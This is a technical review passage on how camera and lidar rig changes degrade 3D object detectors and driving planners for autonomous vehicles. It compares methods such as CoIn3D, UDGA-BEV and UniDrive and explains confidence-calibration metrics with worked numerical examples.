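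A compromise is to render real scenes from new camera positions. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, used a benchmark that does this with nuScenes recordings. It tests end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images into a planned path. The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths, then the percentage of planned paths that would have caused a collision.

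| Model | Original height | 1.0 m higher | 0.7 m lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.72 / 0.22 | 0.73 / 0.47 | 0.74 / 0.22 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.87 / 0.54 | 1.01 / 0.30 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 / 0.08 | 1.46 / 0.81 | 1.21 / 0.20 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 / 0.26 | 1.06 / 1.29 | 5.01 / 5.44 |
| World4Drive with added 3D features | 0.49 / 0.32 | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.14 |

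VR-Drive, which was trained on views rendered from many camera positions, was the most robust overall. Hashimoto and colleagues added features from a large pretrained 3D geometry network to World4Drive instead of training it on extra views. These features removed most of the performance loss from the height changes, but World4Drive still collided more often than VR-Drive.

Path errors are a weak measure of how well a model perceives its surroundings. AD-MLP, a model in the same comparison that receives the car's motion but no images, had an average path error of 0.29 m, lower than that of any model in the table. A model's path error could therefore rise only slightly, as VAD's did, even if its detection became much worse.

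The benchmark also supports the finding about camera parameters. When the cameras moved 1 m along the direction of travel, the path error of the model with added 3D features rose to 6.61 m. Hashimoto and colleagues then kept the new images but computed the model's 3D position inputs from the old extrinsics, and the error fell to 0.51 m, almost the original value. They did not repeat this test for a change in height.

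## How bird's-eye-view detectors fail on a new camera rig

A bird's-eye-view detector takes the focal length, position and orientation of each camera from a calibration file. If engineers install a new camera rig and supply its calibration file, the detector's geometric calculations will be correct for that rig. Accuracy can still fall sharply, because the detector's learned weights are tuned to the images and calibration values of the old rig.

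### How three designs use the calibration file

*CoIn3D* divides multi-camera detectors into three families and tests one from each: BEVDepth, BEVFormer and PETR.

BEVDepth builds on a method that Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, introduced. For each position in the image features, a network computes a feature vector c, which describes what is visible there, and a probability α_d for each depth d on a fixed list. The feature at depth d is

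c_d = α_d · c

Philion and Fidler used depths from 4 to 45 m in steps of 1 m. The software converts every combination of pixel and depth to a 3D point, using the camera's intrinsics and extrinsics. It then assigns the points to a top-down map with cells 50 cm wide and adds up the features in each cell. A second network finds objects on this map. BEVDepth keeps this procedure but also trains the depth probabilities on lidar measurements.

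The step that converts a pixel and its depth to a map cell has no learned weights, so it is correct for any camera with a correct calibration file. But the depth probabilities come from a network trained on the old cameras. If they peak at 22 m for a car 30 m away, the car's features land 8 m too close, though on the right line of sight. BEVDepth also feeds the calibration values into its depth network through a small learned module. With only one rig in the training data, that module can't learn how other values should affect the depth estimate.

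BEVFormer works in the opposite direction. For each cell of the map, it takes 3D points at several heights, projects them into the images and collects the image features around those pixels. This projection is also correct for a new rig. However, all points along a line of sight project to the same pixel, so geometry alone can't determine which cell contains a car. The learned attention weights have to infer the cell from the car's appearance, which depends on focal length. The network also learns how many pixels away from each projected point to collect features, and with a longer lens, the same number of pixels covers a smaller part of the car.

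PETR detects objects without building a bird's-eye-view map. For each image position, it calculates the 3D coordinates of points along the line of sight. A small network turns these coordinates into a position code, which PETR adds to the image feature. PETR then compares the features from all cameras with a set of object queries, which are learned vectors that each stand for one possible object. On a new rig, the coordinates are still correct, but the network that encodes them was trained only on coordinates from the old rig. Cross View Transformers showed a similar weakness in tests by Klinghoffer and colleagues, where they performed worse with the new rig's correct extrinsics than with the old rig's extrinsics, which were wrong for the new rig but familiar from training.

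### Early tests with missing and added cameras

Philion and Fidler designed their network to accept any number of cameras and tested this flexibility in 2020. Their scores are map IoU, as in the tests by Klinghoffer and colleagues, so they are not comparable with detection AP.

In one test, a network trained on four of the six nuScenes cameras was given the other two only at test time. Its IoU rose from 26.5 with four cameras to 27.9 with six, while a network trained on all six reached 32.1. The added cameras pointed in new directions but had the same focal length as three of the four training cameras. The test therefore shows that the network could use a camera in a new position, but it does not show whether the network could handle a new lens.

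Leaving out one random camera from every training sample made the network more robust to missing cameras. This training also gave the best result with all six cameras, which Philion and Fidler attribute to the network learning how the images relate. When they removed single cameras at test time, losing the rear one reduced performance the most because it has the widest view.

A complete change of rig was much harder. The network scored 43.1 for cars on Lyft after training on Lyft, but 21.4 after training on nuScenes, a drop of 50%. The score of an ordinary convolutional network without built-in projection dropped by 77%, from 30.7 to 7.0, so the built-in projection helped.

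### Direct transfer between datasets

Detection scores fall even further. In Wang and colleagues' results, which *CoIn3D* repeats, a BEVDepth detector trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo has an mAP 93% lower than one trained on Waymo (0.040 against 0.552). The gap is also 93% from Waymo to nuScenes (0.032 against 0.475), and it is 81% from nuScenes to Lyft (0.112 against 0.602). From Lyft to nuScenes, the gap is 75% with Wang and colleagues' reference score for cars alone, but 79% in *CoIn3D*, which uses their higher reference score for five merged vehicle classes (0.475).

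When a detector is trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, or the reverse, even its few correct detections may be due in large part to chance. Their average position error was 1.30 m in both cases. This average includes only boxes within 2 m of a true object, and boxes placed at random within that distance would be off by 1.33 m on average.

BEVFormer and PETR fail too. After training on nuScenes, BEVFormer scored 0.149 mAP on Lyft and 0.054 on Waymo, and PETR scored 0.013 and 0.048. *CoIn3D* gives no target-trained scores for these two, so we can't calculate their domain gaps. BEVFormer's score on Lyft is uncertain, since *Towards Generalizable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection via Perspective Debiasing* reports 0.084 for the same transfer, possibly with a different version of the detector.

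These two designs got the heading and size of objects wrong, as well as their position. Their heading errors were between 1.24 and 1.61 radians, where random headings would average 1.57. Their size errors were about 0.75, meaning that predicted and true boxes had an IoU of only 0.25 even after alignment. A difference in car sizes between the datasets can't explain this, because BEVDepth's size error was 0.27 or less on the same transfers.

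### How CoIn3D describes the camera to the network

*CoIn3D* gives the network several maps that describe the camera at every image position, and trains it on rendered views from many rigs so that it can learn what the maps mean. On the new vehicle, the detector needs only the camera images and the calibration file.

The procedure starts with the inverse focal map, which multiplies all image features by 1/f² to cancel the effect of the focal length f on how many features an object contributes. If one camera has k times the focal length of another, the same car covers k² times as many pixels and so contributes k² times as many features. At the image width used for BEVDepth, the focal lengths are about 550 pixels for nuScenes and 750 for Waymo, so a car covers nearly twice as many pixels in a Waymo image.

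The next map contains the ground depth, the distance at which the line of sight through each pixel would meet a flat road. Engineers can calculate it from the calibration file. If the road satisfies A·x + B·y + C·z + D = 0 in camera coordinates, the depth at pixel (u, v) is

z(u, v) = −D / (A · X + B · Y + C), with X = (u − cx) / fx and Y = (v − cy) / fy

For a level camera, this is CHARM3R's ground-plane formula, but CoIn3D gives the result to the network only as an input, so the network can learn when to rely on it.

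A ground gradient map shows how quickly the road's depth changes from one image row to the next. With a focal length of 550 pixels, one row about 30 m away covers about 1.05 m of road for a camera 1.5 m high and 0.76 m for one 2.1 m high. The map stores the logarithm of the inverse of this depth change, plus one, because the raw values vary too rapidly for stable training.

The last map, called a Plücker ray map, describes each pixel's line of sight with six numbers:

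d = R · K⁻¹ · p, m = t × d

Here p is the pixel, K is the intrinsic matrix, and R and t are the camera's rotation and position on the vehicle. The vector d gives the line's direction, and m fixes its location. Because all cameras use the same vehicle coordinates, the values also show how their images fit together.

CoIn3D uses a small convolutional layer to combine the ground depth, gradient and ray maps, adds the result to the scaled image features, and then appends the original maps to those features. These steps don't depend on how the detector finds objects, so they work with BEVDepth, BEVFormer and PETR.

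### Training on rendered rigs

CoIn3D produces images from other rigs by reconstructing each training scene from lidar scans, camera images and labels. It separates moving objects from the background, builds a surface model of each and computes a depth for every pixel. It then turns the pixels into coloured points in 3D space, which software can render from new camera positions at about 450 images per second, fast enough to create new views during training. Half of the training samples are rendered and half are real images, which CoIn3D randomly resizes to vary the focal length.

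According to the supplement to *CoIn3D*, the rendered cameras have between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original focal length and sit 1.5 to 2.2 m above the ground. Their yaw varies by up to 20°, their tilt by up to 2° and their horizontal position by up to 20 cm along each axis.

The training ranges include most of the differences that the experiments test. Starting from nuScenes images, the focal lengths range from 385 to 770 pixels at BEVDepth's image width, which covers those of Lyft and Waymo (about 400 to 750). The camera heights of all three datasets are also in range. The detector has therefore trained on geometry similar to the new rig's, though not on any images from it. The results don't show how well it would work on a delivery robot with cameras 70 cm above the ground.

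The next table shows mAP with CoIn3D for all three designs.

| Transfer | Detector | Direct transfer | CoIn3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | BEVDepth | 0.040 | 0.381 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | BEVFormer | 0.054 | 0.249 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | PETR | 0.048 | 0.200 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | BEVDepth | 0.112 | 0.375 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | BEVFormer | 0.149 | 0.237 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | PETR | 0.013 | 0.332 |
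| Waymo → nuScenes | BEVDepth | 0.032 | 0.349 |
| Lyft → nuScenes | BEVDepth | 0.102 | 0.303 |

CoIn3D closed 67% of BEVDepth's mAP gap from nuScenes to Waymo and 54% of the gap from nuScenes to Lyft. It improved PETR far more on Lyft than on Waymo, where PETR's average position error was still 1.14 m.

The method also helped when one detector had to serve several rigs. The *CoIn3D* supplement reports a BEVDepth trained on all three datasets together and scored on cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers:

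| Tested on | Trained on that dataset only | Trained on all three | Trained on all three with CoIn3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 0.255 | 0.267 | 0.358 |
| Lyft | 0.290 | 0.312 | 0.455 |
| Waymo | 0.298 | 0.306 | 0.381 |

Part of this gain probably comes from more varied training images, regardless of the rig. CoIn3D raised BEVDepth's mAP from 0.475 to 0.529 even when training and testing both used only nuScenes.

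### Which parts of the method matter

To find out which components were responsible, *CoIn3D* tested BEVDepth with different combinations of them on the transfer from nuScenes to Waymo. "Camera module" refers to the part of the original BEVDepth that receives the calibration values.

| Training views | Camera information | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| original | camera module | 0.040 |
| original | all four maps | 0.215 |
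| varied | none | 0.041 |
| varied | camera module | 0.190 |
| varied | focal map | 0.332 |
| varied | focal map, ground depth | 0.365 |
| varied | focal map, ground depth, gradient | 0.375 |
| varied | all four maps | 0.381 |

Varied views alone left mAP at 0.041, but it rose to 0.332 once the detector also received the focal map. Facil and colleagues had earlier found that varied views alone were not enough for a depth network either, because an object's size in the image is ambiguous when the camera is unknown.

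Results with the original camera module support this explanation. Like CAM-Convs, the module did not help when all training images came from one rig, but it raised mAP to 0.190 when the views varied.

The three geometric maps together added another 0.049. The ray map contributed only 0.006 of that, perhaps because the ground maps already contain much of the same information. In shorter training runs, adding only ground depth to the focal map gave 0.274 and adding only the ray map gave 0.272, so the two seem largely interchangeable.

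With all four maps in place, resizing real images raised mAP from 0.215 to 0.314, but the average position error of matched boxes grew from 0.89 to 0.99 m. Adding rendered views raised mAP to 0.381 and reduced the error to 0.69 m. Positions may be more accurate with rendering because it also changes the camera's height and direction, while resizing imitates only a new focal length.

### How much of the loss comes from the cameras

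nuScenes and Waymo also differ in streets, vehicles and labelling rules, so the domain gap of 93% overstates the effect of the cameras. The ablation shows that they still account for much of it. The four maps contain nothing about roads or labels in the new city, yet they raised mAP from 0.041 to 0.381 with the same training views.

The *CoIn3D* supplement includes a more direct test. It renders the nuScenes scenes with the original cameras and again with Waymo's, keeping the places, objects and labels the same, then tests BEVDepth on the version with Waymo's cameras.

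| Detector, tested with Waymo's cameras | Rendered nuScenes scenes | Real Waymo scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer from nuScenes cameras | 0.126 | 0.040 |
| CoIn3D | 0.401 | 0.381 |
| Target-trained | 0.436 | 0.552 |

Changing only the cameras in rendered nuScenes scenes caused a domain gap of 71%, which CoIn3D reduced to 8%. On real Waymo data, CoIn3D left a gap of 31%, most of which probably comes from differences in streets, vehicles and labels. This split is approximate, because rendering nuScenes images for Waymo's longer lenses magnifies them without adding detail, which may lower all the scores on the rendered scenes.

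Changing only the position or tilt of the cameras can also cause large losses in accuracy. *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* reports a CARLA test of BEVDet, another detector based on the Lift, Splat method. Raising the cameras by 65 cm lowered mAP from 0.848 to 0.280, and tilting them by 5° lowered it from 0.811 to 0.491. These changes altered how the images looked as well as the extrinsics.

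Klinghoffer and colleagues found Lift Splat Shoot itself fairly tolerant of a higher camera. Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement with the BEVDet test. The matched boxes in that test were 1.36 m off on average, which is too far for the stricter nuScenes distance limits, but a car's predicted area on a map can be off by that much and still overlap its true area.

### Training for consistent depth

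Two earlier methods try to make BEVDepth's map more reliable without training the network on data from new rigs. Both also predict depth for a shared virtual focal length, as Wang and colleagues' DG-BEV does.

PD-BEV, the method in *Towards Generalizable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection via Perspective Debiasing*, checks the map from other viewpoints during training. It estimates the height of objects on the map, places a virtual camera at a random position and renders the map's features as that camera would see them. A small network predicts object centres and sizes in this view, and PD-BEV compares them with the labelled boxes projected into the same view. A car at the wrong distance on the map appears in the wrong place from most other viewpoints, so the comparison penalises depth errors. The extra networks aren't needed after training, so they don't slow down the detector.

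PD-BEV raised the mAP of BEVDepth, trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft, from 0.114 to 0.304. A detector trained on Lyft reached 0.598. Most of the gain seems to come from the virtual focal length, because the version without PD-BEV's own additions already reached 0.279. The results for BEVFormer, which has no depth network to correct, are consistent with this. Its mAP rose only from 0.084 to 0.208, while BEVDet's rose from 0.104 to 0.296.

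PD-BEV can also train on unlabelled images from the new rig. A 2D detector marks objects in these images, and training adjusts the bird's-eye-view map until the view rendered from it matches those detections. The method relies on 2D detection because it transfers better to a new dataset than 3D detection, which has to estimate each object's distance. Adding these images raised the score only slightly, from 0.304 to 0.316.

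UDGA-BEV, the method in *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection*, uses the areas where neighbouring cameras overlap, which cover about 30% of the image. It takes a pixel p_i from camera i with predicted depth D_i and calculates where the same point should appear in camera j:

D_j · p_j = K_j · T_j⁻¹ · T_i · K_i⁻¹ · D_i · p_i

Read from right to left, the formula converts the pixel to a 3D point in front of camera i, moves it to vehicle coordinates and then to camera j's coordinates, and projects it into camera j's image. Training penalises any difference between the point's calculated depth and the depth the network predicts at that pixel. A second penalty compares the colours at the two pixels. Because neighbouring cameras capture the same object from different angles, the network is trained on a change of viewpoint that resembles a change of rig.

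The table compares the mAP of these methods on BEVDepth.

| Transfer | DG-BEV | PD-BEV | UDGA-BEV | CoIn3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 0.297 | – | 0.349 | 0.381 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 0.303 | – | 0.326 | 0.349 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 0.287 | 0.304 | 0.324 | 0.375 |
| Lyft → nuScenes | 0.268 | 0.263 | 0.281 | 0.303 |

CoIn3D leads in every row, but some margins are only about 0.02, and the studies define vehicle classes differently. The contribution of the overlap penalty is also hard to judge. In UDGA-BEV's ablation on the transfer from Lyft to nuScenes, replacing lidar depth supervision with this penalty raises the score from 0.102 to 0.262. That is no higher than the 0.268 of DG-BEV, which doesn't need overlapping cameras. UDGA-BEV can't help on rigs whose cameras don't overlap.

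### Adapting the detector with a few labels

UDGA-BEV has a second stage for teams that can label some images from the new rig. It adds small networks called adapters alongside the existing layers and trains only the adapters, which have 8.8 million parameters, compared with 51.7 million for the whole detector. Each adapter's output is added to the output of the layer beside it. The original weights stay unchanged, so a company can switch the adapters off and use the original detector on its old vehicles.

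| Share of new labels | Lyft → nuScenes | nuScenes → Lyft | Waymo → nuScenes | nuScenes → Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.326 | 0.349 |
| 1% | 0.404 | 0.462 | 0.409 | 0.378 |
| 5% | 0.444 | 0.506 | 0.448 | 0.424 |
| target-trained | 0.475 | 0.602 | 0.475 | 0.552 |

For nuScenes, 1% is only about 280 labelled samples. With 1%, adapters gave a higher mAP than fine-tuning all of BEVDepth's weights, which reached 0.369 from Lyft to nuScenes and 0.390 from nuScenes to Lyft. With 5%, full fine-tuning came closer, at 0.434 and 0.473. The full fine-tuning runs apparently started from a detector trained without the overlap penalty, so the adapters may account for only part of the difference.

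The benefit of adapters depended on which parts of the detector had them. With 5% of the nuScenes labels, adapters in the detection head alone lowered mAP from 0.281 to 0.237. Adding them to the network that processes the map raised mAP to 0.322, adding them to the step that converts images to the map raised it to 0.409, and adding them to the image network raised it to 0.444. The conversion step also produced the largest gain in the transfer to Lyft. This is consistent with the geometry, because that step contains BEVDepth's depth estimate. Tanaka and colleagues also found that adjusting only the head did little for a lidar detector.

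### Warping images to a virtual rig

*UniDrive* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) changes the images instead of the network. It converts the images from every rig to the views that a shared set of virtual cameras would have. The detector uses these views both in training and on every vehicle, so its input always has the same focal lengths and camera positions.

To fill a pixel in a virtual image, the software must locate the point in the scene that the pixel shows. UniDrive assumes a flat road and calculates the distance at which the pixel's line of sight would meet it. If that distance is below a chosen limit, the method treats the point as part of the road. Otherwise it places the point on a curved surface at the limit distance. It then projects the point into the real cameras and copies the colour, averaging the colours if several cameras see the point.

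If the virtual camera is at the same position as the real one, the assumed distance doesn't matter, because all points on a line of sight through the real camera also share a single pixel in the virtual image. UniDrive can therefore correct a new focal length or direction exactly. A shift in position creates errors where the assumed distance is wrong. For example, the line of sight through a car's rear window continues to the road beyond the car, so UniDrive assumes too large a distance for the window. If the window is 10 m away and the assumed distance is 20 m, a sideways shift of 50 cm puts the window 25 pixels from its correct place at a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

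To limit such errors, UniDrive searches for the virtual rig that best fits a given set of real ones. It samples candidate rigs, measures how far the warped corners of labelled boxes land from their correct directions, and draws the next candidates near the best ones. It gives more weight to errors on distant objects. The search needs the calibration of all rigs in advance.

Li and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, driving the same routes with eight rigs and recording 20,000 frames with each. The detector was BEVFusion-C, the camera-only version of BEVFusion, which also projects predicted depths onto a map. The table shows mAP, out of 100, after training on six cameras with an 80° field of view. The third column gives the focal-length formula's result for a car 30 m away.

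| Test rig | Focal length (pixels) | Expected distance estimate | BEVFusion-C | With UniDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 80°, as in training | 953 | 30 m | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| 6 × 80°, other placement | 953 | 30 m | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| 5 × 75° | 1,043 | 27 m | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| 6 × 70° | 1,143 | 25 m | 16.4 | 68.9 |
| 6 × 60° | 1,386 | 21 m | 1.8 | 59.6 |
| 8 × 50° | 1,716 | 17 m | 0.4 | 61.2 |
| 4 × 95° | 733 | 39 m | 3.8 | 55.9 |

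BEVFusion-C's score falls as the expected distance error grows, even though the roads, vehicles and labels stay the same. Moving the cameras without changing their lenses lowered the score by only 3.4 points. The rigs also differ in the number of cameras, but this seems to matter less. The detector scored higher with the 75° rig, which has one camera fewer, than with the six 70° cameras.

UniDrive removed most of the loss. On the six 60° cameras, it scored 59.6, 14% below the 69.3 of a BEVFusion-C trained on that rig. It also raised the score from 63.9 to 68.8 when trained and tested on nuScenes' own arrangement of five 70° cameras and one 110° camera, perhaps because the virtual cameras all have the same focal length.

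UniDrive did much worse on real images. The *CoIn3D* supplement reports that it reached an mAP of 0.264 when trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft, and 0.144 when tested on Waymo. DG-BEV, which mainly rescales the predicted depth, did better on both. *CoIn3D* attributes UniDrive's poor results to distortion caused by warping. That explanation is consistent with the 60 cm difference in camera height between nuScenes and Waymo, but the test was run by a competing method's team, and the streets and labels changed along with the cameras. Li and colleagues ran no tests on real data.

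### Different designs, different weaknesses

Bader and colleagues tested more designs in simulation. They recorded the same 115 CARLA scenes with 14 rigs and trained BEVDet, BEVFusion, PETR and Fast-BEV on one rig at a time. Fast-BEV projects image features into a 3D grid without predicting depth. Even on the rig used for training, average mAP was only 0.090 to 0.163, so the relative drops in mAP are more informative than the absolute scores.

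BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely when the field of view was unlike any in their training data. One rig differs from the basic one only because its cameras have a 90° field of view instead of 65°. By the focal-length formula, a detector trained at 65° would place a car 30 m away at 47 m on that rig.

Bader and colleagues also tried to predict these losses from the calibration files alone. Their Rig Contrastive Distance pairs the most similar cameras of two rigs and adds up the differences in position, direction and field of view, with a penalty for extra or missing cameras. They fitted its weights on variations of one rig, then used it to rank eight others by predicted loss. The rank correlation with the measured losses, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.72 for BEVDet, 0.73 for BEVFusion and 0.80 for PETR, but only 0.10 for Fast-BEV. A company could use such a measure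 to decide which vehicle to collect new data for, but not to estimate how much accuracy the detector would lose.

Bader and colleagues conclude that camera position matters most, because it received the largest weight. That is weak evidence, since the weights multiply quantities in different units. Their other test, removing one term at a time, is more useful. Without field of view, the correlation fell to 0.33 for both BEVDet and BEVFusion, which estimate depth from the image. PETR's correlation hardly changed without field of view, but fell to 0.22 without camera position. PETR may be more sensitive to position because its codes contain 3D coordinates that shift with the camera.

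Training on several rigs helped only in part. Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on a mixture of six rigs, keeping the total amount of data the same as for a single rig. On three unfamiliar rigs, its mAP was 38%, 48% and 71% below that of detectors trained on those rigs. The mixture improved average transfer, but some detectors trained on a single, well-chosen rig did better. CoIn3D's ablation suggests a possible reason. BEVFusion uses the calibration file to project features onto the map, but its depth estimate may also need camera information to benefit from varied rigs.

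## What a confidence score measures and why it can stay high

A loss of accuracy after a sensor change would be less dangerous if the detector's confidence scores fell too. The driving software could then slow the car or rely on other sensors. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the scores will fall, because it fits them to recordings from one sensor configuration.

### How a detector learns its score

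For each candidate object, the network computes a raw number z, and the sigmoid function converts it to a score s between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the basic form of training, the loss for a candidate with confidence score s is −log s if it is a real object and −log(1 − s) if it is background. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 candidates that produce nearly the same features in the network, and 800 of them are cars. The average loss is lowest if all 1,000 get a score of 0.8, so training pushes scores towards the frequencies in the training data. If only 300 of 1,000 candidates with these features are cars in data from a new sensor, the score is still 0.8 because the network's weights have not changed.

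Scores are often wrong on the original sensor too. A network that classifies every training example correctly can lower its loss further by pushing scores towards 0 and 1, and it then gives similarly extreme scores to its mistakes on new data. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, describes this overfitting as a major reason for unreliable scores. Many detectors use the focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples. According to Küppers, it reduces overconfidence but can also make scores too low.

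A confidence score can stay high on unfamiliar input. In *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection*, Melotti, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained six image classifiers on cars, cyclists and pedestrians, then tested them on trees, poles and seated people. Many of the scores were close to 1, although none of these objects belonged to a class the classifiers had learned. The test used new kinds of objects, not new sensors, so it doesn't show whether scores also stay high when the lidar or camera setup changes.

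A class score is also a poor measure of how well the box fits. *GACE* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2023) explains that many lidar detectors therefore also predict the IoU between their box and the true one. The detectors combine this prediction with the class score. But the network learns to predict IoU from the same training scans as the class score, so both can be wrong on a new lidar for the same reason.

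### How lidar points affect precision

Schinagl and colleagues measured the precision of the SECOND detector on the Waymo Open Dataset. Precision was higher for vehicles that the lidar hit from behind, perhaps because licence plates reflect strongly, and lower for vehicles 6 to 13 m long, which may be rare in the training data.

For pedestrians, precision depended on the number of lidar points and on where they fell. Detections were reliable only if some points fell in the top quarter of the box, around the head and shoulders. Precision also rose as the points covered more of the person's height. About 30% of the labelled pedestrians in the dataset have fewer than 20 points.

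A sparser lidar removes much of this evidence. With 64 beams over 27°, the rings are 30 cm apart at 40 m, so at least one hits the top 43 cm of an unobstructed person 1.7 m tall. With 16 beams, the rings are 1.2 m apart, and only about one pedestrian in three is hit in that top 43 cm.

The detector's score doesn't make full use of such evidence. Grouping points into voxels discards part of their exact distribution, and the part of the network that computes the score doesn't receive the box's predicted size and heading. Schinagl and colleagues calculated that if SECOND's scores perfectly separated its correct detections from its false ones, AP would rise by 4.0 points for vehicles, 10.7 for pedestrians and 13.7 for cyclists, without any new boxes.

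Their method, GACE, recovers part of this gain. A small network computes a new score from the original score, the box, its distance and viewing angle, the number and spread of points inside it, and information about neighbouring detections. At Waymo's harder difficulty level, GACE raised SECOND's AP from 57.8 to 63.3 for pedestrians and from 56.6 to 64.7 for cyclists, but only from 62.7 to 63.2 for vehicles.

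The relationship between geometry and correctness seems to hold across some sensors. Schinagl and colleagues trained GACE on SECOND's Waymo detections and applied it to a PV-RCNN trained on KITTI. AP rose from 53.6 to 61.1 for pedestrians and stayed at about 82.8 for cars. Both datasets use 64-beam lidars, so the result doesn't test a change to a sparse lidar. GACE is designed to separate correct detections from false ones, which it can do even if the share of correct detections among those scored 0.8 isn't 80%.

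### Adding depth uncertainty to a camera detector's score

An image can show clearly that an object is a car but give only weak evidence of its distance. *OCM3D* (2021) points out that a high 2D detection score means an object is easy to recognise, not that the detector has located it accurately in 3D. *Boosting Monocular 3D Object Detection with Object-Centric Auxiliary Depth Supervision* (2022) gives the example of a distant but clearly visible object, which tends to get a high score even if its depth is very uncertain.

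Several monocular detectors therefore multiply the 2D score by a second factor for the 3D position:

s_3D = s_2D · s_position

*MonoRUn* (2021) trains this factor on the overlap (IoU) between predicted and true boxes. The target is 0 for an IoU of 0.25 or less and 1 for 0.75 or more, and it rises linearly in between. *DID-M3D* (2022) instead predicts an uncertainty u for the depth and uses e^(−u) as the factor, which shrinks as the uncertainty grows.

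*GUPNet++* calculates the probability that the depth is accurate enough for the box to count as correct. It treats the depth error as a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, and uses

s_position = 1 − exp( −√2 · Δd / σ )

Here σ is the predicted standard deviation of the depth, and Δd is the largest depth error that still leaves an IoU of 0.7. For a 4.5 m car facing directly away from the camera, Δd is 0.79 m. The factor is 0.89 if σ is 0.5 m and 0.53 if σ is 1.5 m.

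The labels contain true depths but no true values of σ, so the network has to learn σ from its own errors. The basic loss is

L = √2 · |predicted depth − true depth| / σ + log σ

For a given error, this loss is lowest when σ is √2 times the error, so the network learns the typical size of its errors on similar training images. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) note that a loss of this kind doesn't guarantee accurate uncertainties. When they trained a lidar detector, the calibration of its uncertainties began to get worse while its position errors were still shrinking.

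A new focal length could even raise the position factor. Suppose a network that doesn't account for focal length has learned to predict a σ equal to 3% of the depth. A longer lens makes a car at 45 m look like one at 30 m, so the network predicts a σ of 0.90 m instead of 1.35 m. The formula above then gives a factor of 0.71 instead of 0.56, although the predicted box is 15 m too close.

A geometric check could reveal this error if it used the correct focal length. *OCM3D* projects the predicted 3D box back into the image and lowers the score if it doesn't fit the 2D box. With the true focal length of 1,500 pixels, a car 1.5 m high placed at 30 m would project to a height of 75 pixels, while its 2D box is only 50 pixels tall. If the software still used the old focal length of 1,000 pixels, the projected box would also be 50 pixels tall, and the check would not lower the score.

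### How researchers measure score calibration

A reliability diagram compares a detector's confidence scores with its precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Researchers sort the detections into bins by score, then plot each bin's precision against its mean score. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, all points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the detector is overconfident, and points above it mean that the detector is underconfident. The detector that Feng and colleagues tested was overconfident at scores below 0.7 and underconfident at higher scores.

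The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), from *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), reduces this diagram to one number:

D-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | mean score in bin b − precision in bin b |

n_b is the number of detections in bin b, and n is the total. Image classifiers use accuracy in place of precision. Küppers explains that this doesn't work for detection, because accuracy would require counting all the empty places where the detector correctly found nothing.

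D-ECE depends on which detections count as correct. If ten boxes have a score of 0.8 and five of them pass an IoU threshold of 0.7, the detector is overconfident by 0.3. If nine of them pass a threshold of 0.4, the same scores are 0.1 too low.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes how boxes with very low scores can also hide a large error. For example, if 90 boxes have a score of 0.8 and a precision of 0.1, the D-ECE is 0.7. Adding 300 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which three are correct, lowers the D-ECE to 0.16, even though the 90 misleading boxes are still there. Researchers therefore often leave out boxes below a minimum score.

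D-ECE treats all correct boxes alike, however well they fit. The location-aware version, LaECE, also takes the position into account. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, adapt it to the nuScenes rule, which matches boxes by the distance d between their centres:

q = 1 − min(d, 2 m) / 2 m

LaECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | mean score in bin b − mean q in bin b |

False detections get a q of 0. If ten boxes each have a score of 0.8 and eight are correct but 50 cm off, D-ECE is 0. Each correct box has a q of 0.75, so the mean q over all ten is 0.6 and LaECE is 0.2. A low LaECE requires a score that reflects position as well as class. The original version of LaECE uses IoU instead of q.

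Some detectors also predict a standard deviation σ for each box coordinate. Miscalibration area (MCA) measures whether these uncertainties match the actual errors. For a normal distribution, the central interval that should contain a share p of the true values is

predicted value ± σ · Φ⁻¹(0.5 + p/2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 m, the 90% interval reaches 82 cm to either side. Researchers count how many true values actually fall inside and add up the difference over all p:

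MCA = ∫₀¹ | actual share inside − p | dp

If the true standard deviation is twice the predicted one, the 90% intervals contain only 59% of the true values, and MCA is about 0.2. If every true value falls outside its intervals, MCA is 0.5.

Beemelmanns and colleagues compute MCA only from correct detections. If the detector places a car 15 m too close, the box doesn't match any true object and is left out. MCA could therefore look good after a camera change even if only a few boxes are in the right place.

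### A worked example with 100 cars

Suppose a road scene contains 100 cars, and every box the detector returns has a score of 0.8. The table compares the old sensor with two possible replacements.

| | Old sensor | Sparser lidar | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| Correct detections | 72 | 32 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cars without a correct box | 28 | 68 | 91 |
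| D-ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

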